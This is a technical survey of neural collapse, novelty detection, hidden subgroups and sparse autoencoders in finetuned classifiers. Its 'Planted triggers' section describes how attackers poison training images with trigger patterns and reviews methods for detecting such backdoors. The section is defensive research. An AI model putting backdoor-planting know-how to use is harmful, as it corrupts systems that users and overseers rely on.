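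Exact neural collapse would violate the lower bound. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, found that limiting the blocks of a ResNet-50 in this way delayed strong collapse until the final layer. They propose leaving the network unchanged and using an earlier layer for detection. To choose it, they divide the total within-class variance by the total variance at each layer and discard layers where this ratio is below 0.2. From the rest, they pick the layer where classifying inputs by the nearest class mean is most accurate.

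For a VGG-16 trained on handwritten digits, this raised the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing from 0.93 to 1.0. For ResNet-18, the AUROC was 0.99 either way. Clothing is easy to distinguish from digits, but the result complicates the advice to detect novelty in the most collapsed layer. A layer may need enough collapse to separate the classes and enough remaining variation to keep novel inputs apart from those classes.

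A researcher who has some novel inputs can check for feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) fits a probability density to the known representations and compares the densities of known and novel inputs. If the two sets of densities don't overlap, no novel input has the same representation as a known one. Overlap doesn't prove feature collapse, because different representations can have the same density. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also warns that the results of such methods vary with the network and its training.

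### What the labels don't require

Feature collapse is likely when the known classes don't require the network to learn what makes a novel input different. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on only airplanes, cats and trucks. The features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks also fit dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

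Li, Lu and colleagues tested whether a better detector could help by training a linear classifier on the representations of both known and novel images. Even with novel images in its training data, the classifier couldn't fully separate ImageNet from a difficult set of novel images. The remaining error was above 5% for a very large DINOv2 model, an image model pretrained without labels. The researchers call this error irreducible for any method that uses the representations, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

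Another part of the error came from irrelevant variation. Keeping only the directions most useful for a particular set of novel images raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others. Someone who doesn't know which novel images will appear can't choose the right directions in advance, so detection can fail even when the representation contains the necessary information.

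### Detection before and after finetuning

A direct comparison of detection before and after finetuning comes from Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They used collections of images from a single domain, such as satellite photographs, tissue samples or playing cards. For each collection, they held out a third of the classes and finetuned a DINOv2 model on the rest. They then tested detection on the held-out classes, such as forests for a model that had seen only other kinds of land, and on images from unrelated domains, such as handwritten digits. The table gives average detection errors over ten collections, with the threshold again accepting 95% of known images:

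| Representation and detector | Held-out classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, distance to nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Finetuned, distance to nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Finetuned, Mahalanobis distance | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| Pretrained filter, then finetuned nearest neighbours | 65.2% | 3.2% |

Finetuning made the model better at detecting unfamiliar classes within the training domain and much worse at detecting images from other domains. Yang, Kar and colleagues attribute the loss to the training images all coming from one domain. Knowing that an image is a tissue sample does not help distinguish one tissue from another, so training does not reward keeping that information. They prove that an idealised form of training, which keeps as little information as the labels allow, discards it completely. Real finetuning stopped well short of this, since the finetuned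 model still caught roughly three quarters of the images from other domains.

They did not report an NC1 ratio for these models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of either change came from tighter classes. It does show that "novel" is too broad a category, because finetuning can sharpen the distinctions between kinds of tissue, which helps detect a new tissue, while weakening the distinctions that separate digits from tissue.

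The last row of the table shows a practical remedy, in which the pretrained model first rejects images unlike anything in the training set and the finetuned model then examines the rest. This does about three percentage points worse on held-out classes but removes most of the error on other domains. It requires keeping a copy of the pretrained model, and the filter works less well when the training set contains odd images. One collection of rock images, which the averages leave out, included outliers such as a marble countertop. These made the filter so permissive that the combined detector missed 52.5% of images from other domains in a finetuned ResNet-50.

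Language models can have similar problems. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a BART model trained to classify sentence pairs from MultiNLI. Its accuracy was 96.3%, but detectors based on its uncertainty failed to flag as unfamiliar over 92% of examples from each of two other collections. One of these, SNLI, uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so treating its sentence pairs as familiar may be reasonable. The other collection is for a different task, and pairs questions with sentences that may answer them.

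### Unexpected groups within a class

Feature discovery looks for groups among inputs that share a label. An early motive was hidden stratification, in which a classifier does well on a class overall but badly on an unlabelled subgroup, such as waterbirds photographed on land. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) looks for these subgroups by clustering a trained classifier's representations within each class. This works only if differences between the subgroups remain in the representations after training.

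A simple calculation shows when a subgroup is visible. Suppose it makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a class, its mean differs from that of the other members by a vector $\Delta$, and both groups have covariance $\Sigma_0$. The covariance of the whole class is then

$$\Sigma_0+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

The gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance along its direction. If the variance within the groups is at most 1 in any direction, this contribution exceeds it when the gap is more than 2 for two equal groups, or more than about 4.6 for a subgroup with 5% of the examples. As with the huskies and poodles, uniform shrinkage leaves the subgroup just as visible. But if finetuning shrinks the gap more than the other variation, small subgroups are the first to stop being visible.

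Yang, Steinhardt and Hu recovered merged classes by clustering despite strong collapse. But those classes were equally large and very different from each other, which makes them much easier to find than a rare subgroup.

Newer methods can use representations from outside the classifier. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) clusters images by combining the classifier's predictions with representations from a separate pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. The separate model can pick up features that the classifier's task doesn't involve, such as scanner artefacts. If finetuning has erased a feature from the classifier, the method can still group images by that feature as long as the separate model represents it. The clusters show what the images have in common, but they don't show whether the classifier uses it.

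### Planted triggers

Security researchers developed similar methods for cases where an attacker causes the problem deliberately. The attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them a wrong label, so that the trained network assigns that label whenever the pattern appears. For example, an attacker might add a sticker to a few images of stop signs and label them "speed limit". The "speed limit" class then contains both real speed limit signs and stop signs with stickers, which receive the same label for different reasons.

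*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) takes the last hidden layer's representations of each class, reduces their dimensions and divides them into two clusters. A planted group should form one of them. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) looks for the direction $v$ in which a class varies most and gives each example the score

$$s_i=\left((h_i-\mu_c)^\top v\right)^2 .$$

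If the gap between the groups dominates the variance, $v$ points along it and the planted examples, being the minority, get the highest scores.

Both methods were much less reliable in later tests. *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports that removing the 15% of examples with the highest spectral scores eliminated fewer than half of the planted ImageNet images and fewer than 30% of the planted traffic signs. Activation clustering could identify more than half of the affected classes, but at that setting it also flagged about half of the clean ones.

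False alarms are hard to avoid because an algorithm set to find two clusters always returns two. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which applies both methods to medical images, therefore ignores the smaller cluster if it contains more than 35% of the class. It then combines cluster membership with each example's rank by spectral score. A natural subgroup that makes up 20% of a class could still trigger a false alarm, although finding that subgroup would be a success if the goal were feature discovery. Someone has to look at the images to tell whether a cluster is an attack or a natural subgroup.

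It is less clear how well these detectors work under strong collapse. *FLARE* (2024) found that no single layer always separated clean examples from planted ones. With one attack, the two groups were distinct in the early and middle layers but less so in the deeper ones, while with another they were hard to separate at almost every depth. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) found that planted images moved towards the mean of their assigned class in the layer before the classifier. They were also less spread out than the clean classes, which might help a detector. These observations are consistent with collapse hiding planted groups, but comparing layers or plotting representations doesn't isolate the effect of collapse.

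Sometimes no examples are available to cluster. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) considers an attacker who hides a whole undeclared class under a known label, without a trigger pattern. The paper's detector reconstructs features of the hidden class using only the trained model. This can succeed only if some part of the model still responds to those features, even if the last layer places both classes at the same point.

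Researchers could test collapse directly by finetuning copies of one pretrained model on data containing the same rare subgroup, some with weak weight decay and some with strong. They could then compare how many members of the subgroup each detection method finds at several layers, at the same false alarm rate. The comparison could include sparse autoencoders, which search for unexpected features without dividing each class into clusters.

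## What a sparse autoencoder can learn from collapsed activations

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but its training objective determines which features it learns. In a collapsed layer, nearly all the variation lies between classes, so the autoencoder can do well on that objective by learning the classes and ignoring a watermark or unusual subgroup that a researcher hoped to find.

### The objective and the usual scores

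The standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as a baseline, turns a representation $h$ into a list of latent activations $z_j$ and then rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_j z_j\,d_j .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent can be inactive. The vectors $d_j$ are the dictionary's directions, usually of length 1, and $b$ is an offset. Training minimises

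$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+L\sum_j z_j .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active latent, and $L$ sets its strength. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, from Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). It drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

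Researchers judge the result by several scores. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\mathbb E[h]\|^2}.$$

Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average representation. A second score is the number of latents active on a typical input, where fewer is better for a given explained variance. A third is the share of dead latents, which never activate. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activating. Up to 90% of their latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 with countermeasures. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a low share of dead latents shows only that the dictionary is in use, and that further tests are needed to check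 whether its latents match the model's features.

The last common score, monosemanticity, is high when the inputs that activate a latent resemble one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines it for images. Let $s_{nm}$ be the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image model, and let $\tilde a_n$ be the latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is the weighted average

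$$\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}.$$

(The paper's printed formula divides by the number of image pairs instead. A latent that responds only to koalas would then score close to zero, yet the paper reports 0.9 for such a latent.) People agreed with the score 79% of the time when they judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing.

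Even when activations haven't collapsed, an autoencoder can score well without finding real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random components scored almost as well as fully trained ones, for example 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of interpretability.

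### One latent for every class

If finetuning has fully collapsed a layer, every activation equals one of $C$ class means in a simplex frame. A TopK autoencoder can then reconstruct every activation exactly with one active latent per input. This works when the offset $b$ is the global mean and the dictionary has $C$ latents, each pointing from the global mean to one class mean. The centred means of different classes have negative inner products, so a goldfish photograph gives the goldfish latent a positive input and every other latent a negative input, which ReLU sets to zero.

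The sparsity penalty favours the same dictionary. The directions have length 1, so by the triangle inequality

$$\Big\|\sum_j z_j\,d_j\Big\|\le\sum_j z_j ,$$

with equality only if all the active directions coincide. The cheapest way to build a vector is therefore a single latent that points straight along it. The penalty makes the reconstruction slightly too short, but no other set of directions does better.

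This dictionary gets ideal scores even though it only repeats the list of labels. It explains all the variance, or nearly all if training includes a sparsity penalty, and uses one latent per input. If it has exactly $C$ entries, none are dead. When each class is a single kind of object, the latents are also highly monosemantic.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sparse autoencoder fully recovers features when two are almost never active at once and no two of their directions have a positive inner product. Collapsed classes in a simplex frame meet both conditions, so the theory predicts that a sparse autoencoder will recover them. When features do occur together, recovery can fail even without a sparsity penalty. In one of the paper's examples, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite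 directions, so they largely cancel. The autoencoder recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

A researcher can detect the problem with carefully chosen scores. A dictionary of 8,000 latents trained on 70 collapsed classes needs only 70 directions, so the other latents will be dead or duplicates. The monosemanticity score can reveal an arbitrary class if a separate model measures image similarity. For a latent that represents the merged class of deer and trucks, about half of the image pairs combine a deer with a truck, which lowers the score. If the collapsed network measured similarity instead, its representations of these images would be identical and the score would be perfect.

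Gao and colleagues also point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input can reconstruct perfectly by placing latents everywhere in the space, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". If the activations have collapsed, an autoencoder can do this with only $C$ latents.

For partly collapsed layers, it is easy to calculate how much the labels alone would explain. Let $\rho$ be the within-to-between variance ratio that Hui and colleagues use. Replacing each example with its class mean explains a share

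$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

of the variance, which is 50% for $\rho=1$ and 99% for $\rho=0.01$. An autoencoder that explains 90% of the variance has therefore added little if the class means alone explain 88%.

This share varies widely across real networks. For representations scaled to unit length, it equals the class separation that Kornblith and colleagues measured, which ranged from 35% to 85% across the loss functions they compared. In all but one of Abrahao's language models, with the next token as the class, it was 9% to 21%. The monosemanticity study trained autoencoders on CLIP, an image model that learned from captions instead of class labels. An autoencoder with one active latent per image explained 31.3% of the variance, and one with 50 explained 74.9%. One latent per image is therefore not enough to describe CLIP's representations, although it would be under full collapse.

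### Details too weak to code

In a partly collapsed layer, some detail remains inside each class, but it may be too weak for the autoencoder to code. Consider a feature of strength $a$ that has its own latent and doesn't overlap with any other feature. The autoencoder chooses the activation $z\ge 0$ that minimises

$$(a-z)^2+Lz .$$

The derivative, $-2(a-z)+L$, is zero at $z=a-L/2$. If $a$ is smaller than $L/2$, this value is negative and the best permitted choice is zero. The result is

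$$z=\max\left(0,\;a-\frac L2\right).$$

With $L=0.2$, the autoencoder codes a feature of strength 1 as 0.9. If finetuning shrinks the feature to 0.05, the autoencoder codes it as zero. A linear probe might still detect the feature, because finetuning may have shrunk the noise around it by the same factor, as in the example of huskies and poodles. So a missing latent is not evidence that finetuning erased the feature.

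*Fixing feature suppression in SAEs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives this threshold and tests its effects on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The post's autoencoders average the squared error over the model's 512 dimensions, which puts the threshold at about 0.5. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. Retraining the dictionary without the penalty removed 24% of the damage the autoencoders did to the model's predictions, and weaker features tended to need a larger proportional correction. This retraining leaves the encoder unchanged, so it can't restore a feature whose latent never activates. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues address the same bias, which they call shrinkage, with a gated autoencoder that computes separately which latents are active and how strongly.

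The threshold assumes that the weak feature has a latent of its own. A wide dictionary can also represent a breed by splitting the class. Suppose that dogs lie at distance 1 from the offset in the "dog" direction, and that huskies and poodles differ by $+d$ and $-d$ along a perpendicular axis, with no noise. The autoencoder can use a single dog latent, or one latent aimed at the huskies and another aimed at the poodles. With $L=0.2$, the loss per dog is:

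| Breed difference $d$ | One dog latent | One latent per breed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.190 | 0.273 | 0.917 |
| 0.05 | 0.1925 | 0.1903 | 0.002 |

Splitting the class always lowers the loss here, even when the breed feature is below the threshold, but the reduction is about 400 times smaller after shrinkage. The husky latent must also rise from 0 on poodles to about 0.9 on huskies over a distance of only 0.1, which requires an encoder weight of at least 9 along the breed axis. Because the reduction in loss is so small, the gradient toward such a weight is weak, and in a dictionary of limited size the latents will go to features that lower the loss more.

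If the split does happen, the latents can be misleading. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* shows that features which occur together can merge. The latent for the broader feature then stays inactive on some inputs where the feature is present. For example, because huskies are always dogs, a researcher might find an apparent "dog" latent that doesn't respond to huskies, since the husky latent also covers the "dog" direction.

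TopK has no penalty and so no fixed threshold, but it allows only $k$ active latents per input. With $k=1$, the class uses the only one, while with $k=10$, nine remain to encode whatever most reduces the remaining error, which could include even a very weak detail. The incentive to learn such a detail is still small, because a detail of strength 0.05 contributes only 0.0025 to the squared error. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in image models, where ReLU autoencoders often shrink features and TopK autoencoders tend to leave dead latents. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues more generally that each design builds in assumptions about how a network represents concepts, so changing the design can reveal some concepts and hide others.

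### Subtracting class means, rescaling and changing layers

To study how examples of the same class differ, a researcher can subtract the class mean from each activation before training the autoencoder. The remaining variance is all within classes, so the autoencoder can't improve its score by learning features that only repeat the labels. If an input has no label, the researcher can subtract the mean of its predicted class. A misclassified or novel input may then leave an unusually large residual.

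Subtracting the class mean also changes what the latents mean. In Waterbirds, about 95% of the waterbirds appear on water, so if water has a strength of 1, their mean contains 0.95 of it. After subtraction, a waterbird on water has 0.05, which is below the threshold for $L=0.2$, while a waterbird on land has −0.95. The autoencoder will therefore code the missing water in images of waterbirds on land and nothing in images of waterbirds on water. This could help a researcher discover that the network represents the background, but only if the researcher looks at the waterbirds on land.

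Subtracting class means does not make a weak feature stronger. To restore a feature of strength 0.05 to 1, the researcher must multiply the residuals by 20, which has the same effect as lowering $L$ from 0.2 to 0.01. The usual preprocessing doesn't do this. Gao and colleagues, for example, scale each whole activation vector to unit length. In a collapsed layer, the class component makes up almost all of that length, so the residuals stay small.

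Rescaling recovers detail that finetuning has shrunk, unless that detail is now too small to distinguish from noise. Dividing each direction by its own standard deviation is riskier because it also enlarges directions that contain only noise.

Another option is to train the autoencoder on an earlier layer, where collapse is usually weaker, but earlier layers may not yet represent the concepts of interest. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) compared autoencoders at layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 of a twelve-layer vision transformer and found semantically richer latents in the deeper layers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues found a similar progression from low-level patterns to high-level meaning among 6,600 features. Gao and colleagues chose layers three quarters or five sixths of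 the way through their language models, expecting many features there but less specialisation for predicting the next token. A similar compromise may suit finetuned classifiers, though the right depth will depend on how many layers the collapse affects.

### Weight decay in small vision transformers

Training on labels seems to make individual directions more specific to categories. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares an image model trained on ImageNet labels with DINOv2, which was trained without labels. It counts the entries in each model's representation that distinguish a broad category, such as insects or fish, with an AUROC above 0.70. The label-trained model had more such entries for 11 of the 12 categories, for example 36 against 6 for insects, and neither model had any for food. These are raw entries, not sparse autoencoder latents. The categories are broader than the training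 labels, so the label-trained model kept some similarities between classes.

*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* (ICML 2026) trained 64 small vision transformers (ViT-Tiny) on traffic signs with different settings, then trained sparse autoencoders on the models. Weight decay affected the autoencoders more than any other setting. When it was below about 0.01, the autoencoders kept reusing the same small set of latents, while diverse latents appeared above that value.

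This appears to contradict the prediction that stronger weight decay, which promotes neural collapse, should leave less detail for an autoencoder to find, but the study's abstract reports no NC1 ratio or other measure of neural collapse. Its statement that the use of features "collapses" refers to the autoencoder's latents, not to the vision transformer's classes.

Collapse could also produce diverse latents. In a fully collapsed model trained on 40 kinds of traffic sign, an autoencoder would use 40 latents, one for each kind. These would look diverse compared with those of an autoencoder that uses the same few latents for every image, but they would encode only the labels. The abstract also links higher monosemanticity and fewer dead latents to reconstructions that better preserve the model's predictions in deep layers, and all three could improve as the classes collapse. To separate the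 two explanations, the researchers could compare the number of active latents with the number of classes, and check whether any latent distinguishes, for example, stop signs at night from stop signs by day.

Alternatively, the models above the threshold may not have collapsed much. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.01 would shrink each weight by only one part in 100,000 per step. This might remove variation left over from the random starting weights but keep the useful detail. If that leftover variation lay in a few strong directions shared by all images, an autoencoder would use the same latents for every image to reconstruct it. This would explain the repeated latents at low weight decay, but it is a guess until someone measures the spread of each class in these models.

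The study does show that autoencoder scores depend strongly on how the underlying model was trained. *ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng) reaches a similar conclusion from 60 autoencoders trained on five pretrained vision transformers. The choice of vision transformer explained over 60% of the variance in five of seven scores, and the autoencoder's settings were the main factor only for reconstruction error. Monosemanticity did not predict how well the latents supported fine-grained classification. In an extreme case, a dictionary with one latent per broad class could have highly monosemantic latents without distinguishing subtypes.

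### Classifiers built from language models

Lack of diversity has also been a problem for sparse autoencoders trained on text classifiers. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) adapted seven language models to four tasks, including sorting news articles by topic and film reviews by sentiment, then trained TopK autoencoders with ten active latents on one representation per text. Some latents activated on a very large part of the dataset and were strongly correlated with one another.

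To prevent this, their version, ClassifSAE, penalises any latent that activates on more than a tenth of the texts in a batch. ClassifSAE also trains a small classifier to reproduce the language model's predictions from a subset of the latents, which the researchers then treat as the concepts. To measure how coherent a concept is, they used a separate model to compare the sentences that activate it. The table gives averages over the four tasks, and higher coherence is better:

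| Language model | Activation rate, plain TopK | Activation rate, ClassifSAE | Coherence, plain TopK | Coherence, ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 20.4% | 9.5% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 29.2% | 9.4% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 20.8% | 8.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| GPT-J | 35.5% | 9.7% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 44.6% | 9.9% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
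| Llama-Instruct | 41.9% | 10.1% | 0.07 | 0.37 |

Collapse may not explain the high activation rates of plain TopK. It could raise them, since a latent that only repeated a label would activate on about a quarter of the articles in the four-topic news task and half of the film reviews. But the rates were highest in Mistral and Llama, the two models whose weights Le Bail and colleagues did not finetune. They used soft-prompt tuning instead, which freezes the weights and learns only a few vectors placed in front of the text. These are also the two largest models, so size could play a part. Le Bail and colleagues attribute the high rates to the small datasets, because the autoencoder trains on the same sentences many times and some latents come to activate on a large share of them. They did not measure how tightly the classes had clustered.

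The results rule out full collapse at the layers studied. An autoencoder always gives identical activations identical codes. If all the articles on one topic had the same representation, each latent would activate on all of them or none, and no penalty could bring its activation rate down to a tenth. Le Bail and colleagues found finer concepts within the news task, such as one for technology companies and another for cybersecurity and spam. They write that their classification loss "does not collapse all concepts into a single one per category". The rise in coherence also suggests that the penalty split the texts into meaningful groups.

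This is good evidence that finetuned classifiers can keep recoverable detail. But for the text-generating models, such as GPT-J, the autoencoder took its input from the next-to-last block, which may be less collapsed than the final representation. The plain autoencoder's low coherence also shows that the usual objective may fail to recover available detail.

Researchers can also deliberately train an autoencoder's latents to follow class labels. The similarly named *ClasSAE* (2026) does this with DINOv3, a model trained without labels. *ClasSAE* gives every patch of a photograph the label of the whole image, yet in a photograph of a Siamese cat and a terrier, the latents assigned to each class activate on the right animal. Latents that match classes therefore don't prove that the underlying model has collapsed, because the autoencoder's training may have produced the match.

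### A finetuned aircraft classifier

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) looked for representations of aircraft parts in a finetuned image classifier. Sharma finetuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, to distinguish 70 aircraft families. The best version, reached after 12 passes through the data, was 92.2% accurate on test images. Sharma then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on activations from the network's last stage, before the network averages over positions, so each photograph supplied 49 vectors.

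The autoencoder explained 99.78% of the variance on test images. We would expect a figure this high under strong collapse, but a weak sparsity penalty can also produce it. Sharma averaged the squared error over 768 dimensions and the penalty over 8,192 latents, then multiplied the penalty by 0.01, which makes $L$ about 0.0009 in the notation used here. Sharma doesn't report how many latents were active on each input, so the near-perfect reconstruction may have used many of them.

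Sharma examined eight latents in detail, chosen by hand to cover different visual features. For each one, the table shows the most common family among the 50 patches that activated it most:

| Main pattern | Most common family | Share of top patches |
|---|---|---|
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737 | 100% |
| Rear landing gear strut and nearby fuselage | Dash 8 | 100% |
| Areas around the wing and engine | Boeing 747 | 100% |
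| Struts between biplane wings | DH-82 | 98% |
| Windows on business jets | Gulfstream | 90% |
| Cockpit area of old warplanes | DHC-1 | 78% |
| Windows on airliners | Boeing 737 | 78% |
| Flap track fairings (covers under the wing) | A330 | 36% |

These latents capture more than the labels. One responds to the landing gear of a Boeing 737 and another mostly to its windows, so the dictionary distinguishes parts within a family. The latent for flap track fairings responds to several families. But most of the eight strongly favour one family, and none cleanly detects a single part. The 737 landing gear latent, for instance, sometimes responds to the engine.

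The part structure is weak evidence against collapse, because the averaged vectors passed to the classifier could still be nearly the same for every Boeing 737. Sharma did not measure the spread of the classes at either stage.

Sharma also tested whether the classifier depends on these features. Blurring the area around the patch that most activated a latent changed the predicted family in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same size. Switching off the latent at all 49 positions never changed the prediction and lowered the correct family's score by only 0.098 on average. The latents therefore pointed to parts of the image that affect the prediction, but the classifier had enough other evidence to make the same prediction without any one of them. Some of that evidence may be in other latents for the same family, which Sharma could test by switching off several at once.

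## Sparse features before and after finetuning

Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder only on the finetuned aircraft classifier, so the autoencoder's latent for Boeing 737 landing gear could reflect something the network had already learned from ImageNet or learned from the aircraft labels. To find out, a researcher has to compare the network's features before and after finetuning.

### Three ways to compare

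The simplest method is to train a dictionary on the pretrained model, freeze it, and run activations from both the pretrained and finetuned models through it. Comparing the two on the same inputs shows which latents became more or less active. But a frozen dictionary has no latent for a feature that finetuning created. Such a feature ends up in the reconstruction error, or it activates old latents that point in a similar direction and is mislabeled.

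A worse fit is also hard to interpret. Suppose finetuning applies the same 60-degree rotation to every representation. The distances between examples and the NC1 ratio stay the same, and a newly trained probe is as accurate as before. But a latent that pointed straight along its feature may now receive only half its former input, which could be too little to activate it. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about features that shift, rotate or split during training. A latent can also stop activating because finetuning shrank its feature below the autoencoder's threshold.

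One way to check for rotation is to fit an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) between a model's activations before and after finetuning. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses such a map to carry a dictionary's weights from one language model to another. If the old dictionary fits well once the map is applied, most of its features have moved rather than disappeared. Weak features hardly affect the overall fit, so they would need separate checks.

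The second method is to train a new dictionary on the finetuned model and match its latents to those of the old dictionary. Järve and colleagues match latents by how strongly their activations correlate over the same images. This works even if a feature's direction has changed, and the new dictionary can include new features. But a missing match may only mean that one of the dictionaries failed to learn the feature. In artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues, even the best autoencoder recovered fewer than half of the known features. A useful baseline is to train two dictionaries on the same model from different random starts and count how many latents fail to match.

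Järve and colleagues use both methods and keep the higher score. This keeps them from declaring a feature lost too easily, but it makes them more likely to count a lost feature as preserved, because the best of thousands of candidate matches can correlate fairly well by chance.

The third method trains a single dictionary on both models at once. This is called a crosscoder. For each input it computes one set of latent activations $z_j$ and uses them to reconstruct both representations:

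$$\hat h^{\text{pre}}=b^{\text{pre}}+\sum_j z_j\,d_j^{\text{pre}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}}=b^{\text{ft}}+\sum_j z_j\,d_j^{\text{ft}} .$$

Every latent has a direction for each model, so features don't need to be matched between the models afterwards. If $d_j^{\text{pre}}$, the direction for the model before finetuning, has almost no length, the latent contributes only to the finetuned model, which suggests that finetuning introduced the feature. But the lengths also depend on the crosscoder's training objective, which can make old features look new or hide new ones.

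### Old visual concepts, new classes

*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* used a frozen dictionary to study how the image model CLIP adapts to new classification tasks. The dictionary, called PatchSAE, has 49,152 latents and reads the next-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. For each class, the researchers found the most active latents before and after adaptation and counted how many stayed prominent, how many dropped out and how many were new. The table gives averages per class for five of the eleven datasets:

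| Images | Kept | Dropped out | New | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Aircraft | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 21.7% | 31.2% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| Satellite photographs | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Accuracy on flowers rose by 32 percentage points, yet the prominent latents hardly changed. The researchers conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. In their tests, the adapted model often classified an image correctly using the same few latents the original model had used to misclassify it. Satellite photographs were the main exception, and the adapted model's accuracy on land types left out of its training also fell from 62.4% to 55.8%.

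However, unlike ordinary finetuning, this adaptation froze all of CLIP's weights and trained only a few extra vectors, called prompts, that enter the network alongside the input. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its representation with that of a short text such as "a photo of a tulip", and the method added prompts to the text input too. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better class descriptions, with little change to the image features.

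Full finetuning changes CLIP much more. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) finetuned the whole image encoder on ImageNet, then applied a dictionary trained on the original model. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.22 to 1.28, which is worse than reconstructing every image as the same constant vector. Only 19% of the original latents stayed active.

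Rotation alone can't explain this result. Morelli and colleagues also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs. CKA equals 1 if the arrangements differ only by a rotation and a change of overall scale, and here it was 0.40. But CKA also falls when some directions stretch and others shrink, as happens when classes contract. The measurements therefore don't establish the researchers' claim that finetuning erased about 80% of the concepts. They would need to train a new dictionary or probes on the finetuned model to tell whether the concepts are gone.

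### Dictionaries carried from base to chat models

Developers turn a base language model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations and instructions. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model still works on the chat model. They replaced the activations of a middle layer in the chat model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted text.

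For Mistral-7B, a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model worked almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model itself. The chat model's prediction loss was 1.70 without an autoencoder, 1.78 with the chat autoencoder and 1.80 with the base autoencoder. The difference in reconstruction was larger, with the base autoencoder explaining 60.9% of the variance and the chat autoencoder 69.2%. A small Qwen model gave similar results.

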